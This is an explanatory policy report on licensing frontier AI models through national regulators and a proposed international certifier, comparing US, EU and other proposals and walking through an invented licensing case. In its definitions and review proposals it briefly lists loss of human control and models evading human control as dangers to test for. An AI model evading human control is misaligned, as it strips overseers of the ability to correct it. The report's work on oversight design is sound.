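# Licensing frontier AI models and developers through national regulators and an international body

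## What is licensed, and what each level of regulator would do

Frontier AI licensing proposals would require a company to get official permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models. In most versions, a national regulator would issue the licence. Several versions add an international body above the national regulators to set minimum standards, check whether each country applies them, and keep or recognise a list of approved models. No such international regime is in force.

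### Frontier models and how developers make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, able to pose serious risks to public safety. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating and answering questions about chemistry, while a narrow model does a single job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists examples of dangerous abilities, including helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and evading human control. Its definition includes any model that could have such abilities, even if nobody has found them yet, because many of the safeguards it proposes have to begin before anyone knows whether the model has them.

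The RAND analyst Gregory Smith explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that a model holds only random values before training. During training, thousands of specialised chips run the model over an enormous body of data and gradually adjust those values until it can write code or pass a bar exam. The learned values are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model for far less than it cost to train, so a thief who copies the weights gets most of what the developer paid for.

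Deployment means putting the finished model to use. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights instead, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

A regulator can't measure a model's abilities before the model exists, but it can count the computation used to train it. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) as a figure probably beyond any model of 2023. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, offered 10^24 as an example, and ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for Britain, uses 10^25. The highest of these is a hundred times the lowest, and a training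 run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be above two of the thresholds and below the third. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computation, so Trager and colleagues would adjust the threshold over time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers twenty jurisdictions outside the two AI superpowers. Seventeen of them define the class of models they govern, but only the European Union and South Korea pair the definition with a numerical threshold.

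### Permission before, or penalties after

One question separates a licence from the arrangements that people confuse with it: may the activity start before an authority says yes?

A licence is permission that a firm must obtain before it begins an activity, and the authority can attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. Registration is weaker because the firm only has to enter itself or its model in an official record. It amounts to a licence only if the authority may refuse or cancel the entry. Certification is a finding that a firm, a person or a product meets some standard. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) treats it as a way to show outsiders that a firm follows the principles it professes. A firm without the certificate can still trade unless a law says otherwise. An audit checks records and conduct against a standard and produces evidence that somebody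 else has to act on. Liability requires no prior permission, but a court may make the firm pay if its model harms someone.

The label a government gives its policy is a poor guide to which of these it has adopted. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Section 3(c), which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) identifies as the most important clause, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", so on paper developers may go ahead without permission. Later that month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice. It cited the administration's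 withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's Fable model and an apparent request that OpenAI confine GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If these accounts are right, American developers face something like a licence without the published criteria that a licensing statute would normally supply.

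US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would create a form of licence by giving the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a covered model before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying, but could also deploy if the government missed its deadline.

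Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead put the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a developer could release a model without the Department of Commerce's permission, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge to stop it. The judge would need to find a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from one of three listed causes. Outside evaluators would have to register with the department. The Gottheimer bill is in committee, and Anthropic's is a private draft.

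### Developers, models and data centres

A regulator can license the developer, the model or the data centre, and Trager and colleagues would license all three. A firm that trains models above a certain size would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has complied with the rules in the past. It would also need separate approval for each large model, and would have to file a description of the training procedure, data and hardware before work began. A data centre with more than, for example, 1,000 high-grade chips would need a licence too, and could not sell computing power to an unlicensed firm or for an unlicensed project. Much of the enforcement of the other two licences would therefore fall to data centre owners, who would have to check for them before selling computing power.

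Whether the model or the company triggers the rules is a separate choice. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should focus on the company, for instance by applying once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount, and should put less weight on the features of any one model. Such a rule could miss a small firm that trained one very large model, but it would still cover a rich laboratory whatever the size of its latest model. Anthropic's framework uses both tests, covering developers that train very large models and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

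Smith also names three stages at which a licence can apply: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft supplies the computing hardware for ChatGPT and would need a licence for its high-performance data centres. OpenAI would need a second licence to train a frontier model in one of those approved centres, and a third to offer the model to customers. Regulators could attach conditions at each stage, such as protecting the weights from theft, testing the model at regular intervals during training, and monitoring it after release. Smith also allows for simpler designs. A government might issue one licence at the outset and require the developer to keep qualifying for it, or it might license only deployment and refuse anyone who had trained the model carelessly.

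Licensing only deployment has better precedents than licensing development too. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to medicines, which a company may sell only after proper testing. But they give several reasons for starting earlier. A thief can take a model's weights before release. Developers use new models internally and test them on paid testers long before the public sees them, and some models may never go on general sale. Anderljung and colleagues had to turn to less familiar precedents for licensing development, namely experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and the American programme that controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

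ControlAI's British scheme divides the stages a little differently. It has a training licence, a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and an application licence for companies that build on an approved model, with automatic approval if the product adds no significant capability. A data centre right at the compute limit would need over three years at full speed to reach ControlAI's training threshold of 10^25 operations, so the compute licence would cover sites much too small to train a frontier model in any useful time. There is a case for such a low limit, since a developer could otherwise split one run among many small providers, which Trager and colleagues also try to prevent.

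### The proposals of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, gave the idea much of its present form. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper notes that they did not necessarily endorse every claim. It proposed standards for safe development, registration and reporting requirements to show governments what developers were doing, and some means of making developers comply. Licensing was the strictest of the compliance measures, which also included voluntary certification and fines after a breach. They considered it "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also worried that hasty rules would lock in bad standards, that regulators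 without expertise would come under the influence of the companies they supervised, and that established firms would gain at the expense of new ones.

In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, published an outline for an AI law. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to "register with an independent oversight body". Licensing would be conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, control of data and reporting of incidents. The outline does not clearly separate registration from licensing or explicitly state whether a company must wait for approval, but it lets the body audit companies "seeking licenses", which suggests that some could fail to get one. It also provides for liability,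 including lawsuits by private citizens, and a public database of models. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as proposed and not enacted. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* later surveyed the powers that US agencies already had over hardware, training and release, and concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need a new statute.

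### National regulators and an international body

In proposals with two levels, national regulators receive firms' applications, examine their models, set conditions and punish breaches. The international body deals with states. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would issue "jurisdictional certification" to states whose rules and enforcement meet the agreed standard, but would not approve firms or models.

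This division of work is partly meant to protect secrets. A government with leading developers on its territory will not want foreign inspectors inside their laboratories. It can also react to a breach faster than an international organisation could. A small country without the experts to monitor its firms could ask the international body to do so, but would still impose the penalties itself.

Other proposals would restrict training directly at the international level. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training, so some runs could not go ahead even if a national regulator approved them. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, lists the coordination of national rules separately from the enforcement of restrictions. The difference is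 large, because a state whose rules are only coordinated with others' keeps the power to approve a training run.

### One application, from filing to revocation

An invented case shows how the parts would fit together. Larkfield is a developer in Estmark, a country that belongs to a regime like the one Trager and colleagues describe, but with a list of approved models added.

In January Larkfield, which already holds a developer's licence, applies to Estmark's regulator for permission to train a new model. The training run would use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about two months' work for a data centre that sustains 10^19 operations a second. In its application, Larkfield describes the data and hardware it will use, how it will protect the weights, and under what conditions it would stop the run. Its cloud supplier, Northmere, would risk its own licence if it started the run before the regulator approved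 it.

The regulator finds a gap in the security plan, has Larkfield close it, and grants the training licence in March. Northmere's records later confirm that the run took place on the machines named in the application.

The examination follows in June. The regulator's staff, an outside laboratory and Larkfield itself carry out evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The model proves very good at finding flaws in other people's software. Its safeguards make it refuse most requests to exploit those flaws, and the regulator has to decide whether that is enough. In August it approves release on the condition that Larkfield runs the model only on servers Larkfield controls, watches for misuse, reports incidents and keeps the weights unpublished.

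The model then goes on the approved-model list, which officially records the models that companies may train, host, sell or use, and the conditions attached to each. Neighbouring Velden accepts Estmark's approval without repeating the full examination, an arrangement called mutual recognition. In October Larkfield improves the model with further training, and someone has to decide whether the old entry still covers it.

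The following spring, inspectors from the international body audit the regulator. They read its file on the model but don't test the model themselves. They find that Estmark's staff accepted several of Larkfield's own test results without repeating them. Estmark has a year to fix this. If it fails, it will lose its certification, and Velden and the other members may then refuse its AI products and stop selling it advanced chips. Those restrictions would hurt every developer in Estmark, including those whose models nobody had faulted.

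That summer, researchers publish a way to defeat Larkfield's safeguards. The regulator temporarily suspends the licence, and Larkfield switches the service off. Larkfield cannot fix the flaw, so the regulator revokes the licence permanently. The list shows the change, and hosts in Velden have to stop as well. Revocation does not disable any copy of the weights stolen in the meantime.

### Four positions

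Some advocates want national governments to start approving models now, with or without an international agreement. Trager and colleagues want national licences, with an international body certifying states. Scher and colleagues, among others, would put the power to approve or halt training at the international level. Opponents reject government licences altogether and propose alternatives such as liability, disclosure and outside evaluation.

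Much of the disagreement is about steps in Larkfield's story. One question is whether the examiners in June could have established that the model was safe enough to license. Others are what an entry on the list covers once the model changes, and whether visiting inspectors could tell a competent regulator from one that merely keeps tidy files. Revocation may achieve little if copies are already in circulation. Estmark, which hosts the developer and has the most to lose from outside inspection, might never have joined, or might have joined and not complied.

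## The case for national approval first, and the laws it starts from

Supporters of national approval want governments to license frontier models at home first and leave international arrangements for later. Their reason is that only a government can send inspectors into a laboratory, fine the company that runs it or forbid a release. If an international body found a dangerous model, it would still have to ask a government to act.

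*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models in the United States, describes how the country came to approve medicines. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped a liquid strep medicine that its laboratory had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left, but more than 100 people died. The following year Congress made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. The United States could do all this with its own inspectors and legislature, without waiting for other countries.

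An international system would also need national regulators. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would certify states, so it would have nothing to certify until at least one state had set up a regulator. Mutual recognition also depends on national regulators, because one government can't accept another's approvals until the other has issued some.

The frontier models that American allies use are overwhelmingly American, as Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. This makes a national start more useful, because a single American statute would reach most of those models. It might also come sooner than a treaty. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely, but a treaty would need the consent of several governments,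 each with its own legislature.

The obvious weakness of a national licence is that a regulator can keep a foreign model out of its own market but can't stop the developer from training it or selling it elsewhere. Rasser accepts that Chinese developers may not be far behind and that their models are cheaper, and he worries that sudden American restrictions will drive customers to them. He answers that companies can plan for the cost of a scheduled review, while the cost of a sudden shutdown has no upper limit. That's a good argument for replacing improvised shutdowns with a fixed procedure, but a weaker one against having no review at all, which would cost developers less than either.

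### Who would have the last word

Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies his proposal would regulate. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and would model their regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only on those four grounds. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

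Amodei did not always want this. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and that a law written then could have created a lot of pointless compliance work and missed the real risks. Anthropic had run into the same trouble with its own voluntary rules. So it supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei says the evidence changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious the risks to cybersecurity had become. His earlier worry still applies to risks that have yet to appear, since rules written for cyberattacks may work poorly for biological weapons.

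Anthropic's (2026) policy framework, published with the essay, leaves open who would make the final decision. A government agency might impose fines and bans itself, or it might have to sue and let a judge decide, as Anthropic's draft bill provides. Anthropic also suggests a safeguard to stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency could act only in three cases: the developer had failed to complete and publish the required reports and evaluations; the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access; or the risk assessment or outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

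That safeguard would shift much of the power to the evaluator. If the agency's own scientists thought a properly qualified evaluator had missed a danger, the agency would have no grounds to act unless the developer's own assessment had found it.

The framework also differs from aviation on timing. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's certificate before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of plane. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would publish their test results when they deploy a model, without waiting for approval, and the agency would then check those and other reports for violations. This is closer to a power of recall, backed by fines and bans on the developer's next models, than to the licensing that Amodei's essay seems to call for.

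Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants a compulsory review of models before release. Under his proposal, Congress would create an independent agency with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as its technical core. CAISI is a small office in the Department of Commerce that already tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The commerce secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, so Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms. He would also fund the agency with money from Congress instead of industry fees.

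He makes a distinction that is easy to miss. Congress would have to create the agency and separately give it legal power to act on what it finds. An agency without that power would leave the government reaching for laws meant for something else. With it, the agency could match the remedy to the problem:

- for a narrow way round a model's safeguards, a patch and monitoring
- for moderate help to people who misuse the model, conditions on release, narrower access and better logging
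- for a dangerous ability whose safeguards users can bypass, temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order and a classified review.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the mildest of the four schemes. Developers of the most capable models would have to let CAISI evaluate them before public release, once CAISI had the staff and skill. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, so developers would not need a licence. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies CAISI's lack of power over releases as a sharp difference from Anthropic's proposal, which appeared eight days later. Under a law like OpenAI's,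 Larkfield could have released its model in August regardless of what Estmark's regulator found in June.

OpenAI adds one penalty that doesn't depend on blocking. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, or buy products built on them for sensitive work. This would matter mainly to companies that sell to the government.

### From application to certificate

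*Certified Safe* has the most complete procedure of the four, and the only one that requires permission to train a model as well as to deploy it. The procedure adapts the FAA's method of certifying aircraft types.

A developer that plans a training run above some large compute threshold must first get a training authorisation from the regulator. The application describes the model, gives a timetable for training and estimates how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator verifies the safety and security measures it has agreed with the developer.

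While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator and the developer draw up a document called the certification basis. The regulator lists each requirement for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets it. For Larkfield, one requirement might be that the model give no real help to an amateur trying to break into an electricity company's network. Larkfield might propose giving fifty amateurs the model and fifty others a search engine, then comparing how far each group gets. The regulator would accept or reject that design before anyone knew the result, which would make it harder for either side to change the test afterwards to suit itself.

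After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results line by line. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card listing the conditions under which the developer may offer the model and instructions for keeping it safe after release.

Copying the FAA is attractive because of its safety record. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024, with over ten million flights a year. But it also lists among the main unsolved problems how to write a complete set of requirements for an AI model and how to design reliable experiments for each one. Aircraft engineers have had decades to work out what a wing must withstand. The FAA's procedure organises evidence well, but some of the tests it would need for AI models don't exist yet.

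The other three proposals rely on an examiner's overall judgement more than on a list agreed in advance. OpenAI would have CAISI assess the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains when it is deployed with those safeguards. Rasser asks for third-party validation and written findings. Anthropic would give the outside evaluator access to the most capable models and the developer's unredacted risk report, and the right to ask questions and get reasonable answers. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

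Since the developer would normally pick the evaluator, Anthropic expects some companies to look for a lenient one. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random when the stakes are high. *Certified Safe* avoids much of this problem by having the regulator set the requirements and check the results itself, but the regulator would need far more scientists of its own.

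### When the deadline passes

Rasser would allow 30 days for an ordinary review before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared, the agency would have 72 hours to examine it and could then impose a temporary restriction, with a full written decision due within 30 days. Rasser argues that three days could be enough, even for a model that its developer has tested for months, because staff would already have results from the ordinary review and would only need to check a specific claim, such as that a certain trick gets round the safeguards.

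OpenAI wants a deadline in the statute but doesn't suggest a number of days. Under its proposal, the developer may release the model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline because it lacks people or hardware. The Gottheimer bill has the same default, as do the standards for the American review in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026). Under those standards, the developer could go ahead after a fixed maximum period unless the government named a legal power to stop it and stated its reasons.

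This default protects developers from a slow or hostile office. It also means that models are approved without review if the regulator is too busy to examine them, and CAISI is small. Rasser puts it at roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. If several developers submitted models in the same month, some might reach the public unexamined.

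American drug law had a similar weakness at first. The 1938 act gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness, according to *Certified Safe*.

*Certified Safe* would have AI developers wait for explicit approval, so they could not release a model if the regulator failed to respond. Delay then harms the developer and anyone who would have benefited from the model, instead of exposing the public to an unexamined one. Whether a model is released or held when time runs out may matter more than the number of days allowed. A 30-day limit with automatic release and a 30-day target without it could look almost the same in a bill, but an understaffed agency that missed the date would let the model through under the first and block it under the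 second.

Anthropic's framework needs no such default because developers never have to wait for approval. Most of its deadlines apply to the companies, which would have to hire an outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, publish a risk report at least every six months, and report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

### Challenging a decision

Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government throughout. No restriction could last without an independently validated finding and a written decision. An order would lapse if officials missed their deadline, and the courts could review the result.

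Anthropic would let developers challenge penalties through a fast-track judicial review. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike and ignore anything about the developer that was irrelevant to the four risks. Requiring the agency to sue before restricting a model would give the developer a hearing first, but litigation can take months, and a dangerous model would stay in use meanwhile. Anthropic would therefore allow temporary restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

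Under OpenAI's scheme, CAISI could not refuse a release, so developers would have no refusal to appeal. A developer that thought CAISI had made a mistake could say so in its published response and release the model anyway.

De Mooy would limit the government to five decisions: proceed, proceed with conditions, deploy to a limited group, wait a fixed time for more evidence, or accept a restriction under a named law. Each decision would come with written reasons, and a developer could appeal to a different part of the government. An appeal would depend heavily on those reasons, since the developer has to know what the government found in order to dispute it.

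### Recognition by allies

Rasser proposes expanding from a national agency to an international arrangement through mutual recognition. He would start with the ten governments in an existing network of AI testing bodies and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Members would first accept one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only in the long run align their export controls. The allies would get some insight into models they already depend on, and their companies would avoid a separate examination in every country.

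Amodei wants a broader coalition of democracies. Its members would coordinate safety rules, share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. OpenAI asks only for compatible safety frameworks and shared methods, developed through the network of national AI safety institutes.

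All three assume that other governments will trust an American examination. Rasser concedes that many allies are trying to depend less on the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable, and he hopes a published procedure with court review would win them back. Also, if the American findings are classified, an ally can accept the conclusion but cannot check it. Conner lists as an open question whether the present American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

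Aviation, the model for two of the four proposals, shows the risk of relying on another country's approval. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and regulators around the world relied on its work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee later named poor FAA oversight as one of the causes. The FAA was experienced and well funded, yet it made a mistake, and countries that relied on its certificate repeated it. Recognition spares each country from repeating an examination, but it also removes a second check that might have caught the error.

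### What authorities can already do

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

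The EU's rules do not require the Commission's approval before a model is released, so the EU has something like a register and a power to withdraw models, but no licence. China comes closer to requiring approval before release, because developers must file public chatbots with regulators.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic supported, as transparency laws. OpenAI treats the same three laws as the basis for a federal minimum that would require developers to test for severe risks, publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents, protect their model weights and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", because the states work out the rules first and Congress then adopts them. Supporters of national approval make much the same argument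 about countries, which would work out the rules before an international body adopts them.

OpenAI then wants Congress to override the state laws that cover the same frontier risks, but Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework.

New York has gone beyond disclosure by requiring developers to register. That requirement has applied since November, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, both from 2026.

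In California, the 2025 text of SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models whose developers asked for it. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits. Both could help build up the pool of outside evaluators that Anthropic and Rasser need, but neither would give an official the power to approve a model.

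| Measure | Must a developer get permission first? | Is there a register? | Can an authority withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, a public list of models with systemic risk | Yes, the Commission can ask for withdrawal and fine a refusal |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No, on paper | None in the order | Not under the order, though agencies keep their other powers |
| Joint Commitment and White House accord | No, both are voluntary | None reported | No |
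| Illinois SB 315 | No | None in OpenAI's summary | None in OpenAI's summary |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, of developers | None in OpenAI's summary |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | No, certification would be voluntary | No general register of models | A certifier could withdraw its certificate but not the model |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | No | Yes, of auditors | No |

### Why observers call the American practice licensing

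The American order of 2 June is Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials use a classified test of cyber abilities to make that judgement, and a developer can ask them during development whether its model qualifies.

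The order's disclaimer about compulsory licensing is narrow. Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises such licensing. It does not forbid officials to use other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce used export controls to require a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models. Whether export law permits this is disputed, but the disclaimer did not prevent the attempt. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer kept waiting for longer than 30 days could not sue under the order alone.

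De Mooy writes that the government ran the process over the summer without publishing criteria or a timetable. Developers probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. About 100 organisations had early access to models under review, and outsiders could not tell how the government chose them. A company in this position can legally release its model but has good reason not to, which is why Conner and others speak of "de facto" licensing.

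The label fits some cases better than others. Officials plainly imposed the restriction on Anthropic. But OpenAI has itself asked for compulsory evaluations, and De Mooy points out that developers might like being able to tell customers that a model passed a government review. A developer that submits its model for that reason is acting much like a firm seeking a voluntary certificate. Outsiders can't easily tell which companies feel compelled, and two episodes in one summer are limited evidence.

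Publishing the rules would settle part of this. In late July, it was still unclear to Hess how the review would run, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary (*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026). CBS News reported that the administration finished the framework in August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but that it was still secret in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Conner found it still unpublished on 13 October.

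The secrecy helps big developers more than open-source ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had seen the rules while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the rules published. Some secrecy is justified, because a published test would tell attackers what officials are looking for. De Mooy answers that for decades the American government published the key length above which export controls on encryption applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the level of computation or ability that triggers a review and keep the tests secret.

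Some of the newer American measures rely on companies to check themselves. The White House and leading developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also signed an accord with the administration. Officials met them on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal controls in place and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The companies choose their own auditors, an arrangement that led Anthropic to worry in its framework about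 lenient evaluators.

On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling AI incidents, and these are also voluntary. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them, an organisation should assess the risks before it starts a training run, and start or resume the run only when its leadership is satisfied. Under a training licence, a regulator would decide whether the run could start or resume.

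Only Congress could turn these requests and promises into the kind of agency Rasser wants. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Since then, the Gottheimer bill has been introduced in Congress, which would make a review compulsory, and Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for the new session. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would make a developer wait for permission. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically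 risky models.

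## The case for national licences under an international certifier

A national licence binds only the developers and data centres that a national regulator can reach. Given this limit, Trager and colleagues worry that a state may loosen its rules to help its own firms, which would give its neighbours a reason to do the same. All of them could then end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen without this competition. Harm from a badly regulated model can also cross borders, because customers abroad can use it over the internet and a thief can carry its weights out of the country on an ordinary portable drive.

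The paper proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO). A group of states would agree on minimum standards for developers and data centres and write them into national law. States certified by the IAIO would restrict their AI trade with uncertified states. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would probably need licences under the scheme, though the paper does not necessarily represent the company's views.

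The design comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits each country's system for overseeing airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground an airline. The American FAA can then bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. Shipping and the fight against money laundering have similar arrangements.

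### Why the certifier would inspect governments

Testing whether a frontier model is dangerous may require more than typing questions into it. Some tests require access to the model's internal values or knowledge of how the developer trained it, which a rival could use to build its own model. If one international body ran these tests everywhere, its staff would learn the most valuable secrets of every leading laboratory. Trager and colleagues note that some states apparently used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to acquire technology. If only the national regulator deals with the firm, the IAIO never needs to see the model.

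Leaving enforcement to national regulators is also faster. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the great powers may disagree for months about what to do.

Secrecy remains a problem even if the IAIO stays out of laboratories, because the people who write the standards need to know what is going on inside them. If a laboratory found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the standard-setters ought to lower their compute threshold, but telling them why would reveal to competitors that such a method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a new threshold without explaining it, or brief only a few trusted officials, as states do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. Officials could also estimate efficiency without seeing the method, by comparing models' test scores with the computation used to train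 them. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would still withhold some information. They think it might be enough for a country's regulator to know about an advance that only that country's firms have made.

Certification would cover both a state's rules and their enforcement, and enforcement is much harder to check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers one example of how outsiders might grade countries. For rules on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), a country gets a B for having a specific policy, but an A also requires regulatory action. The assessors grade cross-border enforcement using public searches, which can turn up a signed cooperation agreement but are unlikely to show whether anyone at the regulator reads incoming safety reports. To check that, the IAIO would need access to the regulator's staff and files.

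### How the three licences fit together

The IAIO could leave each state some freedom over how to meet the standards. One way to meet them is through the three licences for models, firms and data centres.

The model licence would cover development and deployment above the compute threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP. It would require the developer or an outside party to assess the model's potential risks, in addition to the description the developer files before training. The regulator would need the technical means to confirm that the training run took place on the hardware listed in the application.

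After a model's release, the regulator would still control access to it and require security measures against unauthorised copying, export, and forbidden kinds of further training or systematic querying. A developer that publishes its weights can't stop others from training the model further, so the requirement to prevent forbidden training could rule out open-weight models above the threshold unless the regulator made an exception.

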